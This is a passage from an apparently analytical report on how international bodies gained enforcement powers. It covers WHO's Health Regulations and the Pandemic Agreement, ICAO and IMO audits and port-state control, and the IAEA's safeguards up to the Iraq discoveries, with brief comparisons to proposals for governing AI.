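The 2005 Regulations also require every state to build "core capacities", such as laboratories and disease surveillance. *The Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa* notes that states were expected to have them by the end of 2012. Two years after that deadline, only about a third of states reported having them, based on their own assessments.

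The Ebola outbreak in West Africa began in December 2013 and killed more than 11,300 people. According to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)*, later reviews concluded that better preparation and a faster, better coordinated response might have prevented most of the deaths. The encyclopedia article *International Health Regulations* reports that seven major reviews agreed that self-assessment was insufficient and called for verification.

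WHO and its partners responded in 2016 with the Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign and domestic experts score a country's capacities from 1 to 5. More than a hundred countries have completed one. The evaluation is the closest WHO has come to level 2, but it is voluntary, and a low score carries no penalty.

The evidence on travel restrictions is better because governments announce them. When WHO declared Ebola an international emergency in August 2014, it advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016) examined how states responded in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*. They searched government, travel and news websites in March and April 2015, and wrote to embassies when these were unclear. They obtained usable information on 187 of the 196 states bound by the Regulations.

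One study found that 58 states, or 31 percent, had exceeded or disregarded the WHO's travel advice on Ebola. Of these, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, eight demanded a medical certificate, and six imposed quarantine. One barred citizens of the affected countries but admitted other foreigners who had worked there. The certificates had little medical value, since symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear and a test may miss the virus until the third day of symptoms.

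More than 58 states may have ignored the advice at the height of the panic, because Rhymer and Speare gathered their data about seven months after the declaration, when some governments had already relaxed their rules. But some of the 58 may not have broken the law, since the Regulations let states exceed the advice under certain conditions. Nobody had the authority to decide which states had met those conditions.

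Chayes and Chayes would look first for a lack of capacity, which fits the missing laboratories but not the entry bans. Ten of 55 high-income countries, including Australia and Canada, refused entry, about the same share as among low-income countries. Fifteen of the 35 countries in the Americas had a ban, compared with one of 53 in WHO's European region. These governments knew the advice and could have followed it. Rhymer and Speare call it a weakness of the Regulations that states face no clear negative consequence.

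The affected countries suffered as a result. *Ebola*, a review of the response, reports that flights into Liberia fell from 27 a week to six as airlines suspended services, and that travel restrictions delayed medical supplies and health experts. Some of this was outside WHO's authority, since the Regulations bind governments and many airlines made their own decisions.

WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020 and recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. Almost every government departed from that advice. By late April the UN's tourism agency found restrictions in all 217 destinations it tracked, and 72 percent had closed their borders completely to international tourists. These figures are limited evidence of defiance, because the virus had spread worldwide by April and many of the measures may have been lawful under the clause that lets states do more than WHO advises.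 But if the rules allow governments to close their borders against WHO's advice, they do little to restrain them.

### The 2024 amendments

COVID-19 was a far larger shock than SARS, and governments considered proposals for stronger compliance procedures. In January 2022 the United States submitted a broad package of amendments to the Regulations. Other members added their own, for more than 300 in all. The United States and the European Union wanted a strong compliance mechanism. Many developing countries cared more about access to vaccines, technology and money, which they had lacked during the pandemic.

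Members agreed on a much smaller set of amendments on 1 June 2024. These created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. They also required WHO to help countries obtain medical products in an emergency. They set up a mechanism to coordinate funding but did not create the new fund that developing countries had requested.

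The compliance proposal became a committee of all parties that must be non-adversarial, non-punitive and "facilitative and consultative in nature only". Its first meeting opened on 31 August 2026 with draft terms of reference that emphasised peer learning. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) of the Third World Network, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would weaken governments' oversight of WHO's secretariat. So the parties were arguing over who supervises WHO, and hardly at all about giving it power to supervise governments.

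Munoz Tellez (2025) observes in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations* that the amendments give WHO no new powers. A WHO statement printed in the Ugandan newspaper *New Vision* likewise describes the organization as a secretariat "without authority to compel action by countries".

Eleven states used Article 22 to reject the amendments anyway: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them said they needed parliamentary approval first and intended to withdraw the rejection later. Some parliaments could not act in time partly because members had voted in 2022 to shorten the period for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to ten, to make the Regulations quicker to update. The other four states had political objections, mostly about sovereignty.

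The American government sent its rejection of the amendments on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Its own proposals had started the process, and it rejected the amendments even though they were weaker than what it had first asked for. A change of president explains most of this reversal. The amendments took effect for the remaining parties on 19 September 2025, so opt-out rule-making still gave WHO new binding text for about 185 states in little more than a year.

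### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Governments also negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. WHO calls it legally binding, but it does not bind any state yet. Members chose an ordinary treaty instead of a regulation under Article 21, so a state has to opt in, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Under its terms, WHO gains no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

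States cannot start ratifying the Pandemic Agreement until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would set aside a share of their vaccines, medicines and tests for WHO during a pandemic, with a target of 20 percent. A working group has been negotiating the details since July 2025 and missed its first deadline, the May 2026 Assembly.

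The main dispute is how to hold companies to their commitments. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reported that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 round called for contracts. African countries want countries or regions to keep pathogen material and data, and to share them with a manufacturer only after it accepts a data agreement with the supplier and signs a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

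Others reply that companies can get the genetic sequences anyway, which would make withholding access a weak threat. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns to Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Pakistan's answer that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get in return.

The contracts matter more for enforcement than the treaty's general promises, because WHO cannot penalise a state but could take a company to arbitration for breaking a contract. It already has such contracts with influenza vaccine makers under a non-binding framework from 2011. A wider version would give WHO its first enforceable claims against companies covering pathogens in general.

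Negotiators have not finished the agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). In September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases could take part, and who an advisory group should report to (Ramakrishnan, 2026). After the November round, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gave May 2027 as the new target.

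The United States will probably stay outside whatever they agree. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Raw Story's *‘They are going to kill us’* (October 2026) reported that the United States was one of three countries to vote against a United Nations declaration on pandemics that welcomed the agreement.

WHO also lost its largest donor. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that WHO cut its 2026–27 budget by 21 percent, from 5.3 to 4.2 billion dollars, and that 2,371 of its 9,401 staff left within six months in 2025. China promised 500 million dollars over five years, but 17 months later nobody could find a record of any payment. China is now the largest payer of compulsory contributions, though The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) found that its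 voluntary donations remained low in 2025. Losing staff weakens even WHO's existing powers, because staff must read the reports and ask governments to verify them.

### Did 75 years raise the enforcement level?

The regulations raised WHO's enforcement authority by less than one level. WHO started at level 1 and can now gather facts without waiting for a government to supply them, which goes beyond self-reporting. It reaches level 2 only where a state consents to an inspection, and it has never had authority at levels 3 or 4. Binding rules evidently do not lead to penalties on their own, even with nearly universal membership and after several deadly epidemics.

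Defenders of the 2005 Regulations reply that the scale misses how information changes behavior. A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose that reporting an outbreak costs a country R in lost trade and travel. If it hides the outbreak and others find out, with probability p, it suffers the same loss plus an extra cost H, because nobody trusts it afterwards. Ignoring the medical benefits of early help, it should report when

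R < p × (R + H)

Suppose a government loses 10 units if it reports an outbreak and 15 if it is caught hiding one. If the chance of exposure is 20 percent, hiding the outbreak loses it 3 units on average, so it hides the outbreak. If the chance rises to 80 percent, the average loss from hiding rises to 12, and reporting becomes the better choice. WHO has made outbreaks harder to hide by collecting unofficial reports and passing them on, without penalising anyone.

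The record gives this some support. After SARS appeared, China took about three months to give WHO official figures. In 2009 Mexico and the United States reported cases of a new influenza early, and within weeks, on 25 April, WHO declared its first international emergency. In the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO's office in China noticed a public statement from Wuhan's health authorities on 31 December 2019 and asked for verification the next day. Officials replied on 3 January, much faster than in 2003 but later than the 24 hours the Regulations allow. China faced no formal consequence. It is hard to say how much credit the Regulations deserve, because the internet and cheap genetic sequencing would have made outbreaks harder to hide anyway.

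The same example shows why the travel bans matter so much. If restrictions double R to 20 and the chance of exposure stays at 80 percent, the expected loss is 20 whether a country hides an outbreak or reports it, so honesty no longer has an advantage. In November 2021 South African scientists announced the Omicron coronavirus variant soon after identifying it. Within days, governments in Europe, North America and Asia stopped flights from southern Africa, against WHO's advice, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in detecting the variant.

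## Aviation and shipping: ICAO and the IMO begin to audit governments

In aviation, a country can lose flights because its government fails to supervise its airlines, and it can regain them by improving that supervision, whereas under the health regulations a government may lose flights for honestly reporting an outbreak. ICAO wrote safety standards from the 1940s but did not begin checking governments against them until the 1990s. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which does similar work for shipping, began such checks in the 2000s.

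### Standards that a state may decline

The Chicago Convention, which founded ICAO in 1944, requires it to adopt international standards on subjects such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and accident investigation. The Council, a group of states that the full Assembly elects every three years, adopts each new standard with two-thirds of its votes. The standard then takes effect within three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all ICAO members register their disapproval.

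Article 38 lets a state decline a standard it finds impracticable or wants to replace with a rule of its own. The state must notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if the Council has amended an existing standard, and ICAO then tells the other members. Even if a government has opted out of an international airworthiness standard, an aircraft that falls short of it must have the shortcomings listed on its certificate and may fly abroad only with the permission of the countries it enters.

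The procedure depends on governments reporting honestly. ICAO had no inspectors who could distinguish a government that complied with a standard from one that neither met it nor declared a difference, so it was at level 1 for gathering facts.

ICAO's powers to judge and punish were much greater on paper. Under Article 84, the Council decides disputes about the Convention when a state involved requests it, and the loser can appeal to arbitrators or the International Court of Justice. If an airline ignores a final decision, Article 87 obliges every member to close its airspace to that airline. Article 88 obliges the Assembly to suspend the voting rights of a state in default. ICAO thus had level 4 authority from the start.

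Governments have rarely used the Chicago Convention's dispute procedure. They have taken about ten disputes to the ICAO Council in eight decades, and the Council did not rule on the merits of one until May 2025, when it found that Russia had broken the Convention in the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice, which suspends the decision until the court rules. No airline has lost its routes under Article 87, and no state has lost its vote under Article 88. To use the procedure, a government must be willing to accuse another in public, and a government worried about unsafe foreign airlines could more easily keep them out of its own airports.

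### American inspectors, then international ones

In January 1990 an airliner of the Colombian company Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, began developing a way to check how other countries supervised airlines that flew to the United States. The programme formally began in August 1992, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. It judges whether the government office that licenses a country's airlines meets ICAO's standards, and does not rate the airlines themselves.

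An FAA team, including specialist inspectors and a lawyer, typically spends a week at the foreign regulator. If it finds failings, the FAA holds final discussions with the regulator before publishing a rating. The rating is Category 1 if the country meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. Under rules from 1995, airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing services to the United States but can't start new ones.

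The United States needed no new authority from ICAO to do this. The Chicago Convention already requires scheduled international flights to have the permission of the country they enter, and American air transport agreements let either side restrict an airline whose government doesn't maintain the agreed safety standards. The United States used the international standard but judged compliance and imposed the penalty itself.

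Other members soon wanted ICAO to assess governments itself. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* recounts that in 1995 some of them complained that it had no means of ensuring that governments met their obligations. ICAO began voluntary assessments, funded by donations, and completed 67 within two years. The assessments confirmed that weak supervision was a worldwide problem, though only the assessed government saw the results. In February 1996, a Turkish charter aircraft crashed off the Dominican Republic and killed 189 people, most of them German tourists. European governments began a joint programme of checks on foreign aircraft the same year.

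In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal and recommended mandatory audits. ICAO's Assembly agreed in 1998 and paid for the audits from the regular budget. Every member had to sign the same memorandum with ICAO, without changes, and the programme started on 1 January 1999. The trade journalist Warwick wrote at the time that the programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers.

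ICAO attributes the change to the results of the voluntary assessments and the wish for common criteria. It doesn't mention the American programme, which must have made ICAO's auditors easier to accept. By 1998 a government that refused them would still have faced the FAA's auditors, and ICAO, unlike the FAA, also examined the United States.

Governments created the audits without changing the treaty. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) lists the amendments that were in force a year after the audits began, and none changes the articles on standards, disputes or penalties. GATT's members had created their panels the same way, by agreeing on a practice that GATT's text neither required nor prohibited.

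### What the auditors look for

ICAO's auditors, like the FAA's, examine eight elements of a government's safety system:

- aviation laws
- detailed operating regulations
- the organisation and powers of the regulator
- qualified technical staff
- guidance and tools for those staff
- licensing and certification
- surveillance of airlines and others who hold licences
- the resolution of safety problems

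They work through a standard list of questions under these headings and ask for evidence. The result is a score for "effective implementation":

score = 100 × satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions

A country with satisfactory answers to 600 of 800 applicable questions scores 75 percent. The world average reached 69 percent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Countries scored lowest on resolving known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out surveillance. Every question counts equally, so a government can raise its score by passing a law before it has hired anyone to apply it. Countries with the same score may therefore differ considerably in how closely they watch their airlines.

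For urgent cases, ICAO has a separate finding, the "significant safety concern". ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains that the government is not supervising its airlines well enough to ensure that they apply ICAO's standards. The finding does not necessarily mean that any particular airline or aircraft is unsafe. It comes close to level 3 because ICAO formally names a state that is failing in its duty, though no court or tribunal is involved.

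ICAO gained the power to audit governments first and disclosed the results only gradually. In 1999 other members saw only a summary of each audit. Under changes made in 2004 they could read the full report, and in 2006 the heads of the aviation authorities agreed to post results on ICAO's public website. The next year members asked for a mechanism to share unresolved significant safety concerns with all of them, and in 2010 the Assembly told the Council to find a way to make these public too. The audits also grew in scope, from three annexes of the Convention to all the safety-related ones by 2005. In the cycle that ended in 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year and required every member to host at least one. Since 2013 it has monitored governments continuously and chosen which ones to visit partly by risk.

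This history fits Bodansky and Diringer's argument about trust well. Governments would probably have refused in 1996 to have their failings posted online, but they agreed ten years later, after seeing how the auditors worked.

### How a bad audit costs money

ICAO can't ground an airline because of a poor audit, but other governments can restrict a country's airlines after one. In early 2015 ICAO found a significant safety concern in Thailand, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The FAA lowered Thailand's safety rating to Category 2 that December. The Thai government replaced its aviation regulator and began recertifying its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017. The United States did not restore Category 1 until 2025.

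The FAA has downgraded large countries too. When it downgraded India in January 2014, 16 of the 88 countries it had assessed were in Category 2, according to Centre for Aviation's *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India’s aviation safety oversight*. Mexico fell to Category 2 in May 2021. The head of its air transport chamber told Skift (2023) that the downgrade had cost national airlines more than a billion dollars. Aeromexico could not fly newly delivered aircraft to the United States, while foreign competitors could expand freely. The chamber is a lobby with a strong incentive to overstate the figure, but airlines do lose money until the regulator improves, so they put pressure on the government.

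The European Union goes further and bans airlines outright. In January 2004 an airliner of the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea, killing 148 people, most of them French. It then emerged that Switzerland had already barred the company without French passengers knowing. The Union has published a common list of banned airlines since 2006, and the list had 154 airlines in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026). The ban can cover every airline that a country certifies, and it has effects outside European airspace because travellers take notice of it. Only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline, according to a survey described in Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety*. Banks treat countries on money-laundering lists with similar caution.

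Losing access does not always bring quick reform. The June 2026 update to the EU's list of banned airlines removed all carriers certified in Kyrgyzstan, in recognition of progress over the past 20 years. The threat also doesn't affect every country. The FAA drops a country from its published ratings once its airlines have stopped serving the United States and its regulator has been out of contact for a long time. A government whose airlines fly only at home or to neighbours that still accept them has little to lose, and its passengers may be the ones who most need a better regulator. Proposals to certify countries' oversight of AI in the same way would also put little pressure on governments that don't depend on foreign access.

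It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the audits themselves and how much from the fear of losing routes. The FAA says it has seen "tangible improvements" worldwide since its programme began, but it gives no figures and is judging its own work. Academic research has concentrated on what a downgrade costs. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) studies Malaysia's fall to the lower category in 2019 using a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. This method can measure the cost of the penalty, but not what an audit would have achieved without a penalty.

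To find out, a researcher could compare countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States or Europe with countries whose airlines did not, before and after ICAO first audited them. If both groups improved equally, the audit and accompanying advice would explain most of the improvement, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. If only the first group improved, the penalty would explain it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would be hard to do well because countries with busy international airlines also tend to have more money for inspectors.

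### A consultative body for shipping

The IMO began with much less power than ICAO. Its founding convention, signed in 1948, named it the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization and described its functions as "consultative and advisory". Several shipping nations feared that it would meddle in their commercial affairs, and the convention took until 1958 to get the 21 ratifications it needed, seven of which had to come from countries with large merchant fleets.

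The IMO started with rules already in place, because governments had been signing treaties on safety at sea since the sinking of the *Titanic*. It took over those treaties and called conferences to write better ones, often in response to accidents. The tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, and in 1973 governments adopted MARPOL, still the main convention on pollution from ships.

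Updating the treaties was harder. An amendment to the 1960 safety convention needed the express acceptance of two-thirds of its parties, and the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never received enough acceptances. Under the 1974 version, a technical amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. The IMO thus gained opt-out rule-making about 15 years after it opened, through the conventions it administered, and it dropped "Consultative" from its name in 1982.

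The IMO took even longer to begin checking governments. In December 2005 its Assembly adopted a voluntary audit scheme, for which ICAO's programme was an obvious precedent. In 2013 it decided to make audits compulsory, and members used the opt-out procedure to add the requirement to the main conventions from January 2016. Auditors from other member states visit the national maritime administration and report on whether it carries out the conventions. The state then submits a plan to correct any failings. The IMO circulates a summary to members but publishes no score, and a country that does badly faces no automatic consequences.

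| | ICAO | IMO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding convention signed | 1944 | 1948 |
| Convention in force | 1947 | 1958 |
| Opt-out rule-making | From the start | From the 1974 safety convention onwards |
| Voluntary audits | From 1996 | Scheme adopted in 2005 |
| Mandatory audits | 1999 | 2016 |
| Publication of results | Scores by country on a public website | Summaries for members |
| Who applies the penalty | Governments that admit foreign airlines | Ports that admit foreign ships |

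After its convention took effect, each body needed more than fifty years to reach level 2 for all its members. ICAO's much stronger founding powers shortened that time by only about six years.

### Ports do the policing

A ship must obey the safety and pollution rules of its flag state, the country where its owner registers it. Many owners choose a flag for its low taxes and light supervision, and a government that earns registration fees has little reason to drive them away with stricter enforcement. If only flag states enforced the IMO's conventions, owners of the worst ships would register them where enforcement was weakest.

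The conventions therefore give powers to the countries that ships visit. Port officials may board a foreign ship and check its certificates. If they have clear grounds to think the ship doesn't match its papers, they can inspect it more thoroughly and detain it until the owner fixes the fault. They must treat ships from countries outside a convention no more favourably than other ships, so an owner can't escape inspection by registering with a government that never signed.

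These powers had little effect while each port used them alone, because a shipowner could use a neighbouring port instead. In March 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European governments put into force the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, in which each undertook to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships calling at its ports and to share the results. Other regions later made similar agreements. The Paris group publishes white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often ports detain their ships. Ships with a black-listed flag face more inspections and can be banned from the whole region's ports after repeated detentions.

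A detained ship costs its owner money every day, which gives owners a reason to avoid flags with a bad record and flag states a reason to improve to keep customers. This system was operating more than twenty years before the IMO audited any government. In aviation, too, the United States was restricting foreign airlines before ICAO sent its first assessors. In both industries, individual governments imposed penalties first, by restricting access to their own territory, and the international body began inspecting governments later.

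### Can the IMO add a carbon price?

By 2025 the IMO had nearly everything an early body lacks: binding conventions, an opt-out procedure, mandatory audits and port inspectors on every continent. It had already used them for expensive rules, such as the January 2020 cut in the sulphur allowed in most ships' fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 percent.

In 2023 the IMO's members set the goal of bringing shipping's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by or around 2050. In April 2025 they approved a draft of binding rules to reach it, the Net-Zero Framework, by 63 votes to 16. Large ships would have to lower their emissions per unit of energy a little further each year, and would be measured against two targets, one stricter than the other. Ships that missed the targets would pay into a fund to help developing countries and support cleaner shipping.

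A ship whose fuel is exactly as carbon-intensive as the framework's baseline would face two targets in 2028, a strict one 17 percent below the baseline and a looser one 4 percent below it. Of every 100 tonnes the ship emitted, 83 would be free, 13 would cost $100 each and 4 would cost $380 each, for a total of $2,820, or about $28 per tonne emitted. By 2035 the strict target would be 43 percent below the baseline, so the ship would owe money on 43 of every 100 tonnes.

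Final adoption needed two-thirds of the votes. Before the October 2025 session, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning, which needed only a simple majority, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. IMO (2025) announced that the session would resume in 12 months and that members would use the time to work towards consensus.

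Governments remained divided at the regular meeting in spring 2026. 55 countries supported the framework with its carbon price and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to *Progress with Net Zero Framework* by IFSMA, a federation of ship captains' associations. If those had been the votes on adoption, the framework would have fallen 16 short of the 71 it needed. Members set up a working group and let governments submit new amendments, according to IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026). In September the framework came through another round of talks largely intact, despite efforts by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*.

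Governments met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not reopen the session that was meant to adopt the framework. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that forcing a decision could complicate the later work on guidelines and verification. His concern is reasonable, since the IMO depends on its members to carry out whatever they adopt. Members agreed instead on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

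The outline is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two targets with a single one that would later split in two, without saying when or how strict they would be. It would also let shipping companies invest in projects that cut emissions instead of paying into the fund, an option based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Companies could earn a return on those investments, so they might profit from missing their targets. The United States prefers a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as a clean fuel, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

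The IMO's enforcement system may even have made the rule harder to adopt. Governments can sign a vague climate pledge expecting little to follow, but a MARPOL rule applies in every port, and inspectors can detain a ship that breaks it. Opponents therefore had good reason to stop the rule before adoption. Downs would predict this of a deep rule, and it counts against the hope that a body with a long record of cooperation can keep adding obligations by habit. The sulphur limit was also expensive, but no great power threatened other members over it.

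Unilateral action could still push the IMO toward a global measure. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, the United States required double hulls on tankers entering its waters, and the IMO adopted a similar global rule in 1992. The European Union has charged for emissions from ships calling at its ports since 2024, and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants a global measure to replace such regional charges so that nobody pays twice. But the United States, which had the most important ports in 1992 and demanded the stricter rule then, is now leading the opposition.

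## Nuclear energy: the IAEA before and after the Non-Proliferation Treaty

ICAO and the IMO took charge of industries that already had international rules. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, no general treaty forbade states to acquire nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. The IAEA is therefore the closest of these cases to an institution created before its rules, and supporters of an "IAEA for AI" cite its narrow early inspections as a precedent, as in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). But the IAEA's founders had already written a power to inspect into its charter, although they did not oblige any state to accept inspections.

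### The plan of 1946

Governments first tried to create a much stronger body than the IAEA. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share nuclear science once the world had "enforceable safeguards" against its destructive use (Fischer 2007). Fischer was a South African diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's charter and then worked at the agency for 25 years.

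At the United Nations in June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission endorsed the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

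Baruch's plan paired a very demanding rule with a very strong penalty, as Downs would advise. It was never adopted because it required Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union preferred having no agreement to accepting this one.

### An agency to promote nuclear energy

In December 1953 President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal, that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium and plutonium to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, the chief purpose was to shrink American and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. When the agency opened, it had no prospect of soon carrying out any of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it.

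Countries that sold nuclear technology preferred to deal with their customers directly. By the end of 1959 the United States had cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and at first it checked for itself how they used its exports. The IAEA spent its early years mostly promoting nuclear technology. It trained scientists, sent out experts and equipment, and encouraged the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine and farming.

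The Agency calls its inspection work safeguards. Safeguards are a system of accounting for nuclear material, backed by inspection, that should reveal whether a state has diverted any of it to weapons. The operator of a plant keeps books, the state reports the totals, and inspectors compare the books with what they can measure. For each period they calculate

missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

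Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 left. If inspectors find 517, the missing 3 kilograms could be due to theft, diversion or imprecise measurement. The Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so the accounts are quite informative at a small plant. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 percent measurement error is 80 kilograms, so the accounts alone could miss enough plutonium for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and leave cameras running between visits.

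The Agency's charter, the Statute, gives inspectors access at all times to any place, person or data they need to account for nuclear material. But Rockwood, one of the Agency's own lawyers, explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (2013) that these provisions are not self-executing, so a state can join the IAEA without accepting inspections. It has to consent to them separately, and in the early years states usually did so because a supplier insisted. The Agency therefore began with authority to inspect and to find breaches, levels 2 and 3 on the enforcement scale, but almost no states were subject to it.

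### Inspection by consent

The IAEA's Board of Governors, now 35 member states, approved the first safeguards agreement in January 1959. It covered one small Japanese reactor and its fuel, and several Board members vigorously opposed it. The Soviet Union likened safeguards to a spider's web that would trap developing countries. Some West European governments saw them as a threat to Euratom, their new nuclear community. India distrusted foreign control of its young industry. According to Fischer, it gave way only when it became clear that it could not get American technology without accepting inspection.

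The Board adopted the first general safeguards system in January 1961, and it applied only to small reactors. The accompanying rules for inspectors reflected members' nervousness about inspections. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The host government chose their arrival airport and route, and its officials could accompany them everywhere.

In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly announced its full support. Fischer gives several probable reasons, including the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis and Moscow's quarrel with China, whose bomb programme it had helped. He considers Soviet fears about West Germany's nuclear programme the most important. In February 1964 the Board extended the system to large reactors, and in 1965 it approved a complete revision. It added reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, in 1966, and fuel factories in 1968.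 Inspectors gained the right to enter plants with large stocks of nuclear material at any time. Enrichment plants, which concentrate the type of uranium that bombs need, remained outside the system.

The United States, Britain and Canada could now ask the IAEA to monitor reactors they had sold abroad. But inspectors could still check only the items listed in an agreement. A government could admit them to an imported reactor and build another next door that they had no right to enter.

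### The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspection a duty

The NPT took effect in March 1970. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Every other party promised never to acquire any, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. A new party had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The treaty also forbids parties to supply a non-nuclear state with nuclear material, or the equipment to make it, unless the material is under safeguards.

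Inspection became a binding rule 13 years after the Agency opened. The details still had to satisfy West Germany and Japan, since the treaty would have had little value without those two countries. Both worried about industrial espionage and resented that the NPT did not require their American, British and French competitors to accept inspectors. The result was the model agreement of 1972, though Fischer dates the Board's approval to 1971.

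The model agreement let inspectors see much more of a country's nuclear activities but limited their access inside facilities. A state had to report all its nuclear material and list every nuclear facility, including empty and unfinished ones, and inspectors checked both the material and the facilities' designs. Agreements from the 1960s had given inspectors access to every place relevant to the listed items. Under the model agreement, routine inspections covered only "strategic points" that the state and the Agency had agreed on beforehand, in plants the government had declared.

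The rule on supply was a major reason countries joined the NPT. Once the treaty was in force, the United States could not legally provide fuel for reactors in Belgium, Italy or West Germany until those countries had ratified it and accepted safeguards. They ratified in 1975, and Japan ratified in 1976. By 1980 almost every industrialised country had joined, but Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had not. These countries had tense regional rivalries and the most to give up by joining.

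The Board also tightened rules by interpretation. Older agreements prohibited the use of listed items for "any military purposes", so a state could still claim that it wanted nuclear explosives for a peaceful purpose such as digging canals. In 1974, the year India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear device, the Board accepted the Director General's view that the phrase ruled out every nuclear explosive, because nobody could distinguish a peaceful one from a bomb. A few states expressed reservations.

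### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had ratified the NPT in 1969 and admitted inspectors to its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the Agency's teams the right to search anywhere in the country. They found an extensive weapons programme that safeguards had missed, some of it in buildings at a research centre that inspectors had visited for years. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots while a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site.

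The Board responded first by reinterpreting agreements already in force. In February 1992 it affirmed that inspectors must verify that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct, so they could look for material the state had left out. It also required governments to submit a plant's design as soon as they decided to build it. The 1972 text had required designs only "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived.

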